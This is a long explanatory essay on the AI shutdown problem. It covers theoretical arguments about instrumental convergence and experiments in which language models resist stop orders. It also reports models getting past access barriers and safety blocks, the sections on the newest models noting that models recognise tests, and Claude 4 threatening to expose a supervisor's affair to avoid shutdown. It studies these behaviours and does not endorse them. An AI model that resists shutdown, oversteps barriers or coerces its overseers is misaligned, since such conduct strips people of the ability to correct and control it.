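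An agent may not pursue survival even when it would help the agent achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with most goals from the claim that most agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), adds that pursuing something has drawbacks. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

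In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad applies this to the off switch. An agent may have many goals, which may include respecting what people want. Suppose a robot would gain 40 points by working on after a stop order, but counts disobeying the operator as a loss of 60. Disobeying would leave it with −20 points and stopping would leave it with 0, so it stops. If it counted disobedience as a loss of only 30, it would gain 10 points by disobeying. The outcome depends on how much weight the robot gives to each goal, but Bostrom's thesis was attractive because it seemed to predict an agent's behaviour without any knowledge of its goals.

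The people most worried about shutdown have in mind a system whose actions are about to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that this case needs the further premise that the system places no value on human welfare, or values something else enough to outweigh the catastrophe. Otherwise, the catastrophe would defeat many of the goals it might have. A robot that wants customers to get their parcels, for example, would fail if there were no customers left. A minor flaw in the system's goals would not be enough, and Thorstad gives the example of one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

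Thorstad also doubts that training will produce such extreme agents. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

That exchange is good evidence that a language model can recognise what people would object to. It's weaker evidence of how a system would act, since the answer had no consequences for the model, and a system could describe human wishes accurately while giving them little weight in its decisions. Thorstad himself notes that an agent with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them. Experiments in which a model can interfere with a stop are more informative about how it would act.

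### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's argument starts from the agent's preference between continuing and stopping, wherever that preference comes from. The agent faces a shutdown button that someone may press. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes the chance of a press but nothing about what happens after a press or without one. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

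- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it expects to happen next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button. It may still care whether someone presses it.
- If it rates two outcomes equally, it doesn't mind having more of a chance of one and less of the other.
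- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it rates A at least as highly as B, and B at least as highly as C, it rates A at least as highly as C.
- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

According to the theorem, an agent like this will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and to get the button pressed if it prefers to stop.

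Suppose stopping is worth 0 to the robot. The operator has a 50% chance of pressing the button if the robot leaves it alone, a 10% chance if the robot obstructs it, and a 90% chance if the robot tries to cause a press.

| The robot's choice | Chance of a press | Average if continuing is worth 10 | Average if continuing is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 5 | −5 |
| Obstruct it | 0.1 | 9 | −9 |
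| Try to cause a press | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |

If continuing is worth 10, the robot can raise its expected value from 5 to 9 by obstructing shutdown, but if continuing is worth −10, it does best by getting someone to press the button.

The proof depends only on the agent's preferences, not on these numbers. Because the agent has no preference about whether it interfered, it values continuing the same whichever action led there, and it values stopping the same too. The three actions then differ only in the chance of a press, so an agent that looks ahead picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

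The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between continuing and stopping, but Thornley's second theorem shows that useful agents of this kind are hard to find. Take an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a short run with four facts to a long run with four, because a short run with three was already as good as the long run.

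Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6, so it has a preference about its own shutdown in at least 30.

This result assumes that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley's neutral agents violate that assumption, because adding an extra fact to either run doesn't make them prefer one run to the other.

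Interfering with a button usually takes time or effort, but the robot in the example would still obstruct it if doing so lost the robot fewer than 4 points. By Thornley's third theorem, a more patient agent will give up more to interfere. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next step than 50 now, and it is about to be shut down after the current step. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up the 50 facts, it will do so to get the 101. Designers usually want patient agents, though, because most useful work involves effort now for a result later.

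The third assumption looks easiest to break, since designers could train the agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley expects this to help but not to give real assurance. The agent might learn only not to block the button, and still try to talk the operator out of pressing it. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak if the agent later found an opportunity far more valuable than any it met in training. Thornley argued in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule out either problem.

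### What a stop request tells the agent

Thorstad's main reply in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is that the theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

One reason is that the request is evidence. Suppose the operator urgently orders the robot to stop, and the robot concludes that there is a 30% chance that continuing would do damage worth −100. Continuing is now worth

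0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23

This is well below the 0 it gets by stopping. The robot would prefer to stop once it put the chance of damage above 1 in 11, about 9%. The same theorem then predicts that it will help the operator stop it. The off-switch game relies on the same effect.

The reply fails if the agent doesn't care about the damage. The robot may believe the operator completely, but if its goals cover only boxes, continuing is still worth 10 points. The request may even make resistance more attractive. If the request raises the chance of a press from 50% to 95%, and obstruction would still cut that to 10%, the robot gains 8.5 points by obstructing instead of 4.

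It also fails if the agent doesn't believe the warning. A robot that is sure the operator has made a mistake may put the chance of damage at 2%, so the expected value of continuing is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. Carey's system with the reversed sign was in this position.

Sometimes the operator asks the robot to stop for reasons unrelated to harm, such as closing the warehouse for the night or replacing the robot with a newer one. The robot then learns nothing that would lower the value of continuing, so it will stop only if its objective gives weight to the request itself.

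Thorstad thinks many agents would violate Thornley's third assumption. An agent that respects people's wishes would distinguish between obstructing a shutdown button that nobody has mentioned and obstructing one after being told to stop. Thornley doubts that training can reliably instil an aversion to such obstruction. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train in this particular aversion only if the agent were already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore people who told it not to.

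Thornley and Thorstad disagree partly about who has the burden of proof. Thornley asks what would justify confidence that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, which an engineer designing a stop needs to know. Thorstad asks what would justify expecting the agent to interfere with the button, which someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe needs to know. The theorem doesn't show how many real systems meet its six assumptions, so it can't answer Thorstad's question by itself.

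### Counting the possible goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, considers agents that maximise reward and counts the possible goals under which they would avoid shutdown. This approach is useful when nobody knows what goals a future system will have. Suppose a robot can either shut down or carry on and then choose between two rooms, and that the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is worth most in two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the robot does better by carrying on. With ten rooms instead of two, shutdown would be worth most in one in eleven of the possible orders.

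Gallow finds that this advantage comes from the later choice, not from survival. In a one-off decision between two actions with different consequences, an agent with randomly drawn desires is as likely to favour one as the other, even if one keeps it alive. Across a wider range of decisions, Gallow finds that such an agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, or give it more choices later. Staying on can do some of these things but doesn't have to, so Gallow concludes that random desires don't, in general, make self-preservation more likely than not.

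Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. If one route lets an agent achieve everything another does and more, no goal favours the narrower route. But in many choices, neither option includes everything the other offers. If one door leads to two rooms and another to two different rooms, nobody can predict which the agent will choose without knowing what it wants. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since they could achieve almost anything.

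All these counts assume that an agent's goals are chosen at random. But developers train a system until it behaves as they want, which should rule out most of the unwanted goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar, two researchers at DeepMind, asked whether the argument still holds after training.

### Goals that fit the same training

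Training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

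Krakovna and Kramar call a reward function a training-compatible goal if the trained agent's actions were optimal under it in every situation the agent met during training. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else, and where none of the states it can reach appeared in training. The rewards of these states don't affect how well a goal fits the training, so swapping them leaves the goal training-compatible.

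Suppose the warehouse robot is in a new building, where it can shut down or go to a loading bay and stay there. It gets the shutdown reward once but the loading bay reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total.

| | Total from shutting down | Total from the loading bay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown worth 20, bay worth 1 a step | 20 | 10 | Shut down |
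| The same two rewards swapped | 1 | 200 | Keep running |

Swapping the two rewards turns a goal that accepts shutdown into one that avoids it, but often doesn't do the reverse. If the bay is worth 5 a step for ten steps and shutdown is worth 1 in total, the robot prefers the bay by 50 to 1. After the swap, the bay is worth 1 a step and shutdown is worth 5, so the robot still prefers the bay, by 10 to 5.

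Each goal that leads the robot to accept shutdown therefore has a partner that leads it to avoid shutdown, and both fit the training equally well. If the robot can revisit n places often enough, each goal of the first kind has n different partners, so the robot would avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in such a family, or at least 90% with nine places. As the discount factor rises towards 1, repeated rewards count for more, so more places qualify. A more far-sighted agent is therefore more likely to avoid shutdown.

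This method of counting comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which showed that an agent doesn't have to be optimal for the argument to work, as long as changes to its target can redirect its choices in this way.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, and that there are finitely many states and actions. They also assume that no reward is negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. They would like others to relax these assumptions and investigate how likely they are to hold.

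The ban on negative rewards matters because the argument reverses when every reward is negative, and most goals then favour shutdown. If the robot loses 1 point for each step in the bay and 20 points once for shutting down, it keeps running, since ten steps in the bay lose it only 10 points. If the two penalties are swapped, it shuts down, since it would lose 200 points in the bay and only 1 by shutting down.

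Thorstad objects mainly to the second assumption, that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he imagines finding someone's unattended albino snake. A person who has learned not to steal will walk away, even if they have never seen an albino snake. If every goal that fits the person's past experience were equally likely, they would have at most an even chance of walking away, and a lower chance if there were other things to do with the snake.

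Suppose the robot has obeyed a stop order in 500 warehouses and then enters a new one with nine loading bays. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, there is at most a 10% chance that it will accept shutdown there, regardless of the 500 earlier cases. But real systems carry over what they have learned, because they respond to features that situations share. A robot with that history would very probably obey the next order too.

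This objection refutes n/(n + 1) as an estimate for real systems. It doesn't show that those systems will generalise as their developers intended. The CoinRun agent also carried over what it had learned, but it had learned to run to the end of the level. A robot that received stop orders only after it had finished its work might learn to stop when the work is done, and ignore an order that came halfway through. Thorstad accepts that today's training may include too few shutdown requests and agrees that adding more would be sensible.

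In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad also questions whether one should count states at all. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, and spends its time on something like counting sheep. Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland if it is large enough, so the designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding enough states. That may sound absurd, presumably because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. If so, one can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states on each side of a choice.

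### Wanting to avoid a stop and being able to

All of these arguments concern motive. In the example with the 50% chance of a press, the robot gains 4 points by obstructing the button, and one can split this gain into two factors:

gain = (fall in the chance of a stop) × (value of continuing − value of stopping) − cost of obstructing

Here the robot's gain from obstructing the button is (0.5 − 0.1) × (10 − 0) − 0 = 4. The first factor measures the robot's ability to obstruct the button, and the second measures its motive. If either factor is zero, the robot gains nothing by obstructing.

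Thornley makes the same distinction with two agents. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. An imaginary agent called Robot knows about its off switch and can disable it, so whether it shuts down depends partly on its preferences. Thornley notes that developers are already giving agents robot limbs, web browsers and ways to communicate with people. These make the agents more useful but could also help them interfere with a shutdown.

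Several of these works acknowledge that a motive to resist shutdown does not mean a system can or will resist. Turner and colleagues write that their agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that a system resists only if some of its available actions can affect the stop and its policy uses them. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent has an incentive to avoid human override whatever its goal, but concedes that this does not predict the agent's behavior unless one also knows how strong the incentive is.

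Carey and Everitt describe a shutdown as a chain of events. The system does something, a person decides whether to ask it to stop, the system decides whether to obey, and then, as a separate event, it shuts down or doesn't. More generally, a stop can fail because nobody orders it, because the order doesn't arrive or reaches software that doesn't act on it, or because other agents or processes that the system started keep running.

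Each of these failures can happen by accident, as when riders passed the man on the escalator without pressing the stop. They are more worrying when the system has a motive to keep running, because they may no longer be independent. An engineer can usually assume that a broken cable and an inattentive operator are unrelated, but that assumption is unsafe if the same agent can influence both.

The obvious counter-argument is that people can cut the power without the system's consent. A circuit breaker in a locked room works whatever the robot wants, so people can install one without first settling the debate about instrumental convergence. Omohundro's argument shows that a chess robot would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, but it doesn't show that the robot could do so if it had no way of reaching the plug or the people near it.

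Cutting the power is only one part of stopping a system, however. Somebody still has to notice the problem and decide to act, and the breaker has to control every machine the system runs on. A warehouse robot may have just one power supply, but a large AI model can run in several data centres at once.

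## Do current language models resist shutdown?

Language models can now operate computers, so researchers can give a model a task, order it to stop and record what it does. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown. How often they do so depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording of the order. Researchers disagree about why models interfere.

### Thirteen models and a maths test

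The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They published their first results in 2025 and a journal paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, in 2026. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on answering problems.

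According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

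Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising because the researchers had asked the models to finish the problems and, given the information the models had, a shutdown would only get in the way. He also warns against reading too much into one study of one task in which nothing harmful could happen, and notes that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. That last point holds only for the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models each resisted nearly every time.

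### Unclear instructions, or a drive to finish?

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda describe their own version of the test, which they ran mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect all the problems before submitting any answers, so an early shutdown would also lose the work it had already done. They ran each variant 1,000 times.

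| What the researchers changed | Runs in which Gemini went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing: no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| They told the model that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| They added that shutdown came before everything else, and explained how to comply | 100% |
| They also told the model that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
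| They kept the original instructions but sent the shutdown after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs per variant.

The 7% is not directly comparable to Palisade's 88% to 95% resistance, even though the figures appear to match, because the two groups measured different things. The Google DeepMind researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next task as a failure. A model that tried to hand in its answers early, or looked around before complying, therefore failed their test but not Palisade's.

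The researchers also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. When it failed to comply, its reasoning was typically that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In a third of these runs, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. That share rose to 89% among the smaller number of failures that remained after the advance warning. The researchers compare this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the puzzle was to get the key without ending the game.

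Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the prompt left unclear which of two instructions took priority, and that this explains the behaviour more simply than a drive to survive. However, their successful prompt made two changes at once, ranking the instructions and telling the model to comply by asking for the next task. They added the second change because Gemini sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by ending its turn without doing anything, which means some of the earlier failures were attempts to comply.

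Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers accept that resistance might reappear in more runs or in a modified test. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than their own when they tried it in their set-up.

The Palisade researchers reply that they never claimed to have found a survival drive. They too attribute the behaviour largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, as their title suggests. But they point out that telling models to put shutdown first did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They also argue that one can find a prompt to remove almost any behaviour, so finding one does not explain much. One can also find a prompt to produce almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard somebody had to search. Palisade's team found shutdown resistance in about the second set-up they tried.

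The explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the test | Unclear instructions | Drive to finish the task | Drive to survive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user puts shutdown above the task | Resistance disappears | It falls but may not disappear | It remains | None in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 or o4-mini, 2% in Grok 4 |
| The shutdown comes after the task | No resistance | No resistance | Resistance | None |
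| The model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | No change | No change | Resistance rises | No change |

A strong drive to survive fits these results badly, though a weak one that explicit instructions can outweigh would fit them.

It is harder to tell whether unclear instructions or a drive to finish the task explains the resistance. One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that the original warning wasn't very ambiguous, and that someone told to hand over their pen when asked during a maths quiz would hardly hide it. Grok 4's 67% is also hard to explain by ambiguity alone, since the user had told it to allow the shutdown even if that meant leaving the task unfinished. A better test would use a plain order from someone whose authority the model can check.

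### Stop orders in ordinary software work

In October 2026, Param Biyani and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a test of how language models respond to shutdown orders. They cut off a recording of an AI agent at work partway through, insert an order to stop, and ask a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature.

The recordings come from three collections. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix faults in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2, they carry out tasks by typing commands. SWE-chat contains real developers' sessions with a coding assistant. The researchers used 50 tasks from each collection and tested six differently worded orders at ten positions in each recording. With seven models, this makes 63,000 tests.

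They counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the shutdown, or tried to carry on working:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
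| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far below those in the maths test. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that resisted shutdown the most in Palisade's tests, was among the most compliant.

But an operator mainly wants to know how often the order works, and a low non-compliance rate doesn't rule out other failures. The researchers put empty or garbled replies in a separate category, because the model had neither stopped nor continued working. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek gave such a reply in 20% of the tests and Qwen in 14%. As a result, DeepSeek registered a stop only 71.5% of the time and Qwen 73.9%. Fable 5 was never non-compliant there, but it failed to register a stop in 6% of the tests.

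Other non-compliant responses were closer to mistakes than to resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses for which the researchers had a reason, the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for a delay, but then used the command for postponing.

### Why the models carried on

Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the order looked suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in such cases. Qwen was non-compliant in 1.8% of the Terminal-Bench tests where the check had confirmed the signature and in 28.7% of the others. The check may not have caused the whole difference, because Qwen chose when to use it.

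Some models put their task first even after confirming that a shutdown order was genuine. Kimi, for example, verified one order and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. When another order came with a warning that the token budget was nearly used up, Kimi treated the order as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

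The reasons for not complying also varied with the order. On Terminal-Bench, when the order cited a production emergency, 71% of non-compliant responses questioned whether it was genuine. When the order was for a scheduled shutdown, 48% of non-compliant responses put the task first.

If models resist shutdown to finish their task, resistance should rise as the end of the task approaches. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it questioned fewer of the later orders. Models therefore seem to resist partly to finish the task and partly because they question the order, and the balance differs between models.

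### Real orders and forged ones

A model that obeys every stop order it reads is not safe either. An example is the agent that shut itself down for a stranger who used its owner's display name. *ShutdownMod* includes a set of tests without signatures, in which the model could not check who had sent an order. In some of these tests, the researchers hid a stop order in a file or database result that the agent read during its work, and the correct response was to ignore it.

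The researchers compare non-compliance with and without the signature system, but they scored the two sets of tests differently. Without signatures, they counted every reply that did not register a stop as non-compliant, including the empty ones. The share of genuine orders that led to a stop is a fairer comparison. On Terminal-Bench, it was:

| Model | Stops with signatures | Stops without signatures | Stops on hidden orders, out of 32 |
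|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check a signature. DeepSeek stopped much less often, mainly because more of its replies were unusable, so adding a security protocol can make a stop less reliable.

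Biyani and colleagues conclude that models with no way to check orders can obey more of the genuine ones only by also obeying more of the hidden ones. Gemini obeyed most orders of both kinds, while Qwen ignored every hidden order and nearly half of the genuine ones. But Fable 5 largely avoided this trade-off. All the hidden orders used the same message, an emergency halt from a human overseer. When that message came through the normal channel, Fable 5 failed to stop only 4% of the time, and when it was in a file or a query result, Fable 5 obeyed it once in 32 tests. It could evidently tell the two apart without a signature, though the samples are small and a more skilful forger might fool it more often.

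Fable 5's results also varied too much between benchmarks for a single average to be informative. Without signatures, it failed to stop after 2% of token-budget warnings on SWE-bench and 70% on Terminal-Bench. In a further comparison of 19 models, the researchers used only a direct order to stop and gave each model one attempt at each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 in none.

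### What the tests leave out

*ShutdownMod* always sends the shutdown order, so a model that would persuade its operator never to send one could still get a perfect score. The test also blocks the model's commands and records only its first response, or its first two if it checks the signature. A recorded stop therefore shows that the model gave the right answer, but not that a running system would have shut down and stayed off.

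The goals in these tests came from the user's instructions. A model might resist shutdown more strongly to pursue a goal it had acquired in training, but the tests do not cover that case. They also do not cover work outside software.

An earlier experiment did give a model a chance to prevent the order. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to invented emails in 2025. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A stop-order test would miss this kind of resistance, because the model threatened the supervisor before the order came.

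Such dramatic scenarios have become harder to use. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was in a test, and the company did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Biyani and colleagues used recordings of real work partly to avoid this problem. They asked two other models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the stop order and 0.79 after it, while those from both benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before it. The 0.79 is less worrying than it sounds, because the same judges gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from real use. But these are only the judges' estimates, and the models under test might have been better or worse at noticing signs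 of a test.

### What the newest models' makers report

Developers soon replace the models tested in these experiments. By December 2026, newer versions had replaced o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least three of the seven models in *ShutdownMod* also had successors: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its successor, Astra. The alignment section includes no test of shutdown orders, but it does report how the models respond to other limits. In one test, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, after a second model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, usually by trying something similar again, and Astra never did.

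Sol had obeyed almost every stop order in *ShutdownMod*. Its 64% suggests that a model that obeys direct orders to stop may still not respect a barrier in the middle of a task. OpenAI ran its tests without the extra safeguards the model has in normal use, and most of the barriers were low-stakes.

Clear instructions made a large difference here too. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have been given internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited its use more explicitly. OpenAI reports that in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs in Astra's reasoning that it knew it was being tested. Apollo therefore regards the low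 rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as weak evidence either way.

The other makers also discuss loss of control in their safety reports. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats loss of control and malicious use as the two main areas of risk. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

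### What a resistance rate says about motive

A high rate of resistance can have several causes besides a survival drive: the model may be trying to finish its task, treating the shutdown order as a possible forgery, or treating the situation as a puzzle. The model's own explanation does not settle which cause applies, because it may not describe what produced the behaviour.

Models may interfere even when their own survival is not at stake. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into models that act to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human behaviour in their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

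A low rate of resistance is just as hard to interpret. The model may have no reason to resist, its training to follow instructions may outweigh a reason it does have, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Perfect compliance in the maths test is consistent with all three explanations.

The discussion under the Google DeepMind post was mainly about how much this matters. One critic argued that Gemini had behaved just as the theory of instrumental goals predicts, trying to avoid shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its task. In the critic's view, the clearer prompt worked only because the model gave explicit instructions more weight. The researchers agreed that the model may have reasoned this way about its task, but they saw no evidence that it would try to preserve itself regardless of the task.

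They care about the distinction because an operator can change a goal that comes from the prompt. If the model follows a rule that shutdown always comes first, the operator can put that rule in every prompt. The critic found this less reassuring, because a model that concludes in each session that staying on would help will behave much like one with a permanent goal of staying on, and operators cannot write a rule for every harmful shortcut it might find.

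Researchers could investigate this by giving a model the goal through further training, so that no sentence in the prompt competes with the order to stop. A reader proposed this for the maths test, and the Google DeepMind researchers replied that they would expect stronger resistance. Biyani and colleagues likewise suggest running their test on models deliberately trained to pursue bad goals.

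## What does Google DeepMind use to stop its own systems?

If separate equipment can stop a system, it matters less whether the system obeys a stop order. Google DeepMind has described such equipment in most detail for systems that run physical machinery, where engineers can state limits as numbers, such as a temperature or a force. For its most capable general models, including language models, Google has published rules on which abilities call for extra safeguards, but they do not require an emergency stop.

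### Cooling a data centre

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Carrying out the recommendations took the operators too much effort, so by 2018 DeepMind had let a new version control the cooling directly at several sites. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe how it works in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then picks the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints.

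Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which work before a new setting reaches the machinery. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. Software then checks the chosen action twice, first in the cloud against limits the operators wrote, then at the data centre against the site's own limits.

The other six deal with what happens afterwards. The cloud system and the site stay in constant communication, and a monitor checks for violations of the safety constraints. If it detects one, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, so that nothing in the plant changes suddenly. Conventional control rules serve as a backup. The operators can take over at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

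### One breach from start to finish

Suppose the air entering the servers must stay below 27°C (the numbers are invented). The AI proposes slowing two pumps, and predicts with high confidence that this will save energy and bring the air to 26°C. The setting passes both checks because 26°C is within the limit. But a third pump is wearing out, and the air warms to 27.5°C.

The monitor detects the breach and automatically takes control from the AI. The plant moves smoothly to its neutral state, and the conventional rules can then run the cooling without the neural networks. These rules might keep the air at 24°C and use more energy, but the servers stay cool while the operators look for the worn pump.

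Here a stop removes the learned controller and leaves the machinery running, as in the Simplex architecture. Turning everything off would have overheated the servers.

The example also shows why DeepMind needed the monitor as well as the two checks. The checks apply to what the AI proposes, so they can't catch a pump fault. The monitor can if its thermometer is accurate, but if it and the AI both rely on a sensor that reads two degrees too low, neither will detect the breach. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the monitor has its own sensors, how quickly it acts, or who decides when the AI may take control again.

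The cooling system kept improving while in service, the situation that most interested Orseau and Armstrong. It improved energy efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later, while its training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao don't discuss whether takeovers affected what it learned. The takeovers may have done little harm, because the networks predict the energy use of each combination of settings. If the records include the settings the backup rules imposed, a takeover just adds accurate data about those settings.

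Missing data could be a bigger problem. If operators always took over on very hot days, the networks would learn little about how their own choices turn out in hot weather. The robot that people always stopped at the top of the loading ramp had the same problem.

DeepMind also accepted smaller savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

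### Robots in an office

Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) describes AutoRT, a system that sends robots around office buildings to collect training data. One AI model describes what a robot's camera sees, and a language model suggests tasks, such as putting a snack on the counter. The language model also decides whether the robot can do each task alone, needs a person to control it remotely, or can't do it. Over seven months, AutoRT directed up to 20 robots at a time and 52 in total. The robots made 77,000 attempts at 6,650 different tasks.

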